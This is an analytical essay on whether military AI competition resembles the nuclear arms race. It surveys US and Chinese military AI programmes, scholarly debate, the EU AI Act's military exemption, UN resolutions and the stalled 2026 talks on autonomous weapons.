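Michel was right that states compete over military AI, and the evidence is stronger in late 2026 than when he spoke. His comparison with the nuclear arms race is less accurate. It captures the fear of falling behind, but AI is much harder to limit than nuclear weapons. Governments have agreed on no binding international rules for military AI since 2023, and the EU AI Act does not cover it.

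### What armed forces were doing in 2023

The United States had begun to organise its military work on generative AI six weeks before the speech. On 10 August 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks created Task Force Lima in a memo, *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (US Department of Defense, 2023). She wrote that capabilities such as large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT, were "growing in popularity, capability, and impact around the globe". The department's *DoD Announces Establishment of Generative AI Task Force* (2023) said the group would analyse such tools and integrate them across the department. *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), from the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO), later described a wider mandate that included developing the tools and monitoring their use.

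This makes Michel's use of "generative" less strange. Language models can summarise intelligence reports, draft operational plans and write code for cyberattacks, though they do not guide missiles. However, a task force that studies a technology is weak evidence of a race, and there are better signs of rivalry from the same period.

Eighteen days after the memo, Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She presented it as a way to counter China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. Washington had also restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, partly to slow its military modernisation. China's 2019 defence white paper had described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. In Ukraine, developers were adding software that let a drone recognise a target and finish its attack after jamming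 cut its link to the pilot.

Diplomats had already raised the rivalry at the Security Council's July 2023 debate. According to the United Nations account of the meeting, Ghana's representative urged the world to restrain "individual national ambitions for combative dominance". Brazil's ambassador predicted "with certainty" that AI built mainly for civilian use would spread to the military.

### What they do in late 2026

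The Pentagon has since moved from studying generative AI to using it widely. In December 2024 it replaced Task Force Lima with a unit to test generative AI in areas such as planning, intelligence, cyber operations and weapons development. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offered commercial chatbots to its roughly three million military and civilian staff. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. The simplest explanation for this instruction is fear of losing a race.

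Less is known about China. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Llama, a downloadable model from the American company Meta, into a tool for military intelligence and decision-making. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the army displayed uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines, but a parade cannot show how much such machines do without an operator.

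Progress on weapons has been slower than talk of a race suggests. Replicator missed its target, and press reports in 2025 put deliveries in the hundreds. Activists say armed drones that can strike independently have appeared in some conflict zones but are not yet widely used, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

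Leaders now speak openly of competition over AI in general. *Roundup* (2026), a report on the September 2026 general debate by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quotes President Donald Trump as saying of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." Trump wanted the United States to keep its lead. French President Emmanuel Macron acknowledged a global race to build the most capable models and said France intended to take part. Neither was speaking mainly about weapons, although Macron wanted closer cooperation on AI in defence, space and cybersecurity. The military competition is now hard to separate from the commercial one because armed forces buy many of the same models as everyone else.

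### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Military AI competition most resembles the Cold War arms race in how rivals reason. Each government would be safer if all of them held back, but none does because each fears the others won't. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, called this a "prisoner's dilemma" at a summit on military AI in February 2026. He told Reuters that Russia and China were moving very fast, which put pressure on other countries both to develop AI and to agree on its responsible use. American and Soviet planners faced a similar problem when they could not see how many missiles the other side was building.

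AI is very different from nuclear weapons, which have one military function and depend on rare materials that governments control. It is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine, and armies use it for payroll as well as targeting. In July 2023, Guterres told the Security Council that AI would be difficult to govern because powerful models were already available to the public, people could move AI tools around the world "leaving very little trace", and private companies led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies.

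The Chinese adaptation of Llama illustrates all three. A private company built a model for general use and published it. Researchers connected to a rival army then downloaded it, so no government had to steal a design or enrich uranium.

Companies can also refuse to cooperate, which weapons laboratories could seldom do in the Cold War. In February 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth responded by declaring the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon. The government had a strong bargaining position because it could turn to a competitor.

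The difference matters most for arms control. American and Soviet negotiators could agree on missile numbers because satellites could photograph silos and inspectors could visit them. Two drones may look identical even though only one needs a pilot's approval to fire, and an army can change one into the other with a software update. The big data centres and specialised chips needed to train the largest models can still be counted, which is why the United States chose chips for its export controls. But those controls do little about small models that run on a drone, or about a large model that somebody has already copied.

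Scholars disagree about whether "arms race" is the right term. Edward Moore Geist, a historian of nuclear weapons and AI, defended the term in a 2016 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*. He argued that the race was well under way because military money had shaped AI research since the Cold War. He also thought a ban on autonomous weapons would miss some of the most dangerous uses of AI, since AI can make war more likely without choosing any targets. He advised managing the race because he believed it could no longer be stopped.

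Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write its policy on autonomous weapons, rejected the term "arms race" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, published in the *Texas National Security Review* in 2021. As scholars of international relations use the term, an arms race requires rivals to increase their arms spending unusually fast in response to each other. Scharre cited an estimate that AI research took up less than one percent of the American defence budget. He also noted that AI is not a weapon, so states cannot stockpile it as they did warheads. But he thought the competition was dangerous. Armies might cut testing short for fear of being second, or speed up combat until people lose control of it, and talk of an arms race could encourage both.

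Scharre's spending figure is out of date. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for fiscal year 2026, and although that category is not the same as AI research, the increase weakens this part of his argument. His point that AI is a general technology still holds. He and Geist also disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, since both expect harm from haste and neither thinks that counting weapons will prevent it.

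Hegseth's memo supports Michel's modest claim that the AI competition is "a little like" the nuclear race. But the comparison is a poor guide to slowing that competition, because the treaties that slowed the nuclear race depended on governments owning the weapons and being able to count them.

### The EU's AI Act excludes military systems

Adopting the EU AI Act worldwide would not have addressed the danger Michel described, because Article 2 exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption covers private contractors as well as armies. The Commission's 2021 draft already excluded purely military systems, and negotiators later added defence and national security.

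The Act's preamble justifies this on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The second argument depends on governments agreeing on such law, which they have largely failed to do. In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature, but that treaty also excludes national defence.

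Because of the word "exclusively", the exemption doesn't cover everything an army buys. A company that sells the same system to the military and to civilian customers must follow the Act, and so must a police force that takes over a military system. The armed forces can still use such a system for military purposes without following the Act.

Another EU law does restrict funding for military AI. The 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, bars grants for lethal autonomous weapons that strike people without meaningful human control over the choice of target. Member states can still develop such weapons with their own money.

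The EU also had a diplomatic position that Michel could have used. Seven weeks before his speech, its representative in Geneva called the discussion of military AI "timely and of great importance" (European Union, *Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain Conference on Disarmament*, 2023). During consultations for the 2024 Summit of the Future, the EU said that military AI must comply with international law, especially international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. It wanted governments to consider the risks of new technologies within the existing arms control and disarmament system.

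The EU holds that people must make decisions about lethal force and remain accountable for them. It favours a "two-tier" approach to autonomous weapons, in which states would prohibit those that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulate the rest. The European Parliament went further in 2018 and called for a binding treaty. EU members Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among seven countries that proposed treaty negotiations in November 2026, ABC News reports.

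### Votes and declarations without binding force

The General Assembly has adopted resolutions on military AI by large majorities, but its resolutions do not bind governments. The summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea started, have produced only voluntary declarations. The positions of three major military powers show how support has changed:

| Text | United States | China | Russia |
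|---|---|---|---|
| Summit in The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | For | Abstained | Against |
| Summit in Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Resolution on military AI, December 2024 | For | For | Against |
| Resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against |
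| Summit in A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Costa Rica had announced the December 2023 resolution in the general debate. It passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A second resolution, in December 2024, received 166 votes and led to informal talks in New York the following May. The 2025 resolution passed by 164 votes to 6 and urged the experts already discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva to finish their draft elements for an international instrument. The United States, which has the biggest military budget of any country, supported the first two resolutions and opposed the third.

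The resolution of 24 December 2024 on AI in the military domain comes closest to Michel's subject because it covers more than autonomous weapons. UNRIC's *The artificial intelligence we want* says that the Netherlands and South Korea drafted it and that it stresses responsible and human-centred use. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it. The resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI and invites governments to exchange views, so states could support it without giving up any system.

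About 60 governments endorsed the declaration at the summit in The Hague, and 61 endorsed the one in Seoul. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration. A US diplomat promoted a separate American declaration on responsible military use of AI at the Security Council in July 2023. Nearly 60 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

The most significant promise between rivals, and the narrowest, came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Guterres had asked governments in July 2023 to agree that humans must always control these weapons, and Singapore had raised a related worry that September. Biden and Xi's statement was political and had no means of verification, but it shows that the two countries could agree on a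 limit when neither saw an advantage in crossing it.

### The 2026 talks on autonomous weapons

One forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, could produce binding rules. Its 128 parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade and agreed on non-binding guiding principles in 2018 and 2019. Its review conference in November 2026 was the last good chance to start negotiations within the deadline Guterres had set, but any party can block a decision because the parties decide by consensus.

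Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority of governments backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen supported a one-year deadline.

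Løvold describes how the text weakened over the last two days. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol". On Friday, a new draft offered a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law. At about two on Saturday morning, the text no longer promised a treaty, but it still included "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three they were gone, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028.

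Løvold, writing for the newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, blames Russia and the United States equally in his headline. In the article, he is harder on Russia, which made the final objections, than on the United States, which helped weaken the text earlier. ABC News also reports that advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty.

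The parties could still produce a binding protocol in 2028, though Russia or the United States could veto it. Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty must now pursue it elsewhere. Governments negotiated the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions this way, after talks under the same convention had disappointed supporters of a ban. The United States, China and Russia joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might make the weapons less acceptable, but it would not bind the states whose competition Michel was describing.

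### The UN's civilian work and Michel's successor

The UN has made more progress on civilian AI. Its High-Level Advisory Body on AI published *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024, and governments adopted the non-binding Global Digital Compact the same month. UNRIC recounts that in August 2025 the General Assembly drew on the advisory body's recommendations to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly limited both to non-military uses. At the Dialogue's launch that September, Baerbock (2025) told governments that it would give every country a voice in shaping AI, in *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first full session for Geneva in July 2026. Xinhua reports that in the September 2026 general debate, Guterres asked for work towards a shared framework for managing AI risks, with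 independent oversight, while Trump rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology. The Security Council took up AI and international security the next day.

António Costa succeeded Michel in December 2024. In September 2025, in *Speech by President António Costa at the 80th United Nations General Assembly*, he spoke of the EU's pioneering regulatory framework for AI and called for equal ambition internationally, a request Michel had not made in 2023. He wanted digital technology to empower citizens, not autocrats or "new oligarchs" of technology. This passage was about rights and democracy, and he did not mention military AI.

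According to heise online's *UN Security Council*, Costa told the Security Council that global guidelines on AI were needed to protect peace and security, and he warned of "miscalculation, escalation, and proliferation". All three terms are familiar from debates about nuclear weapons. Costa was more specific than Michel about what might go wrong, and he asked governments to act.

On 24 September 2026 Costa told the General Assembly that the UN should have a central role in setting global standards for AI. The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026) quotes him saying that AI "cannot be regulated by a few major global companies". He wanted the UN to work through the Global Digital Compact and the Global Dialogue. "We need an AI that serves humanity, not controls it," he said, according to Xinhua's *European leader backs int'l courts at UN* (2026).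 Neither report mentions any proposal from him on military AI.
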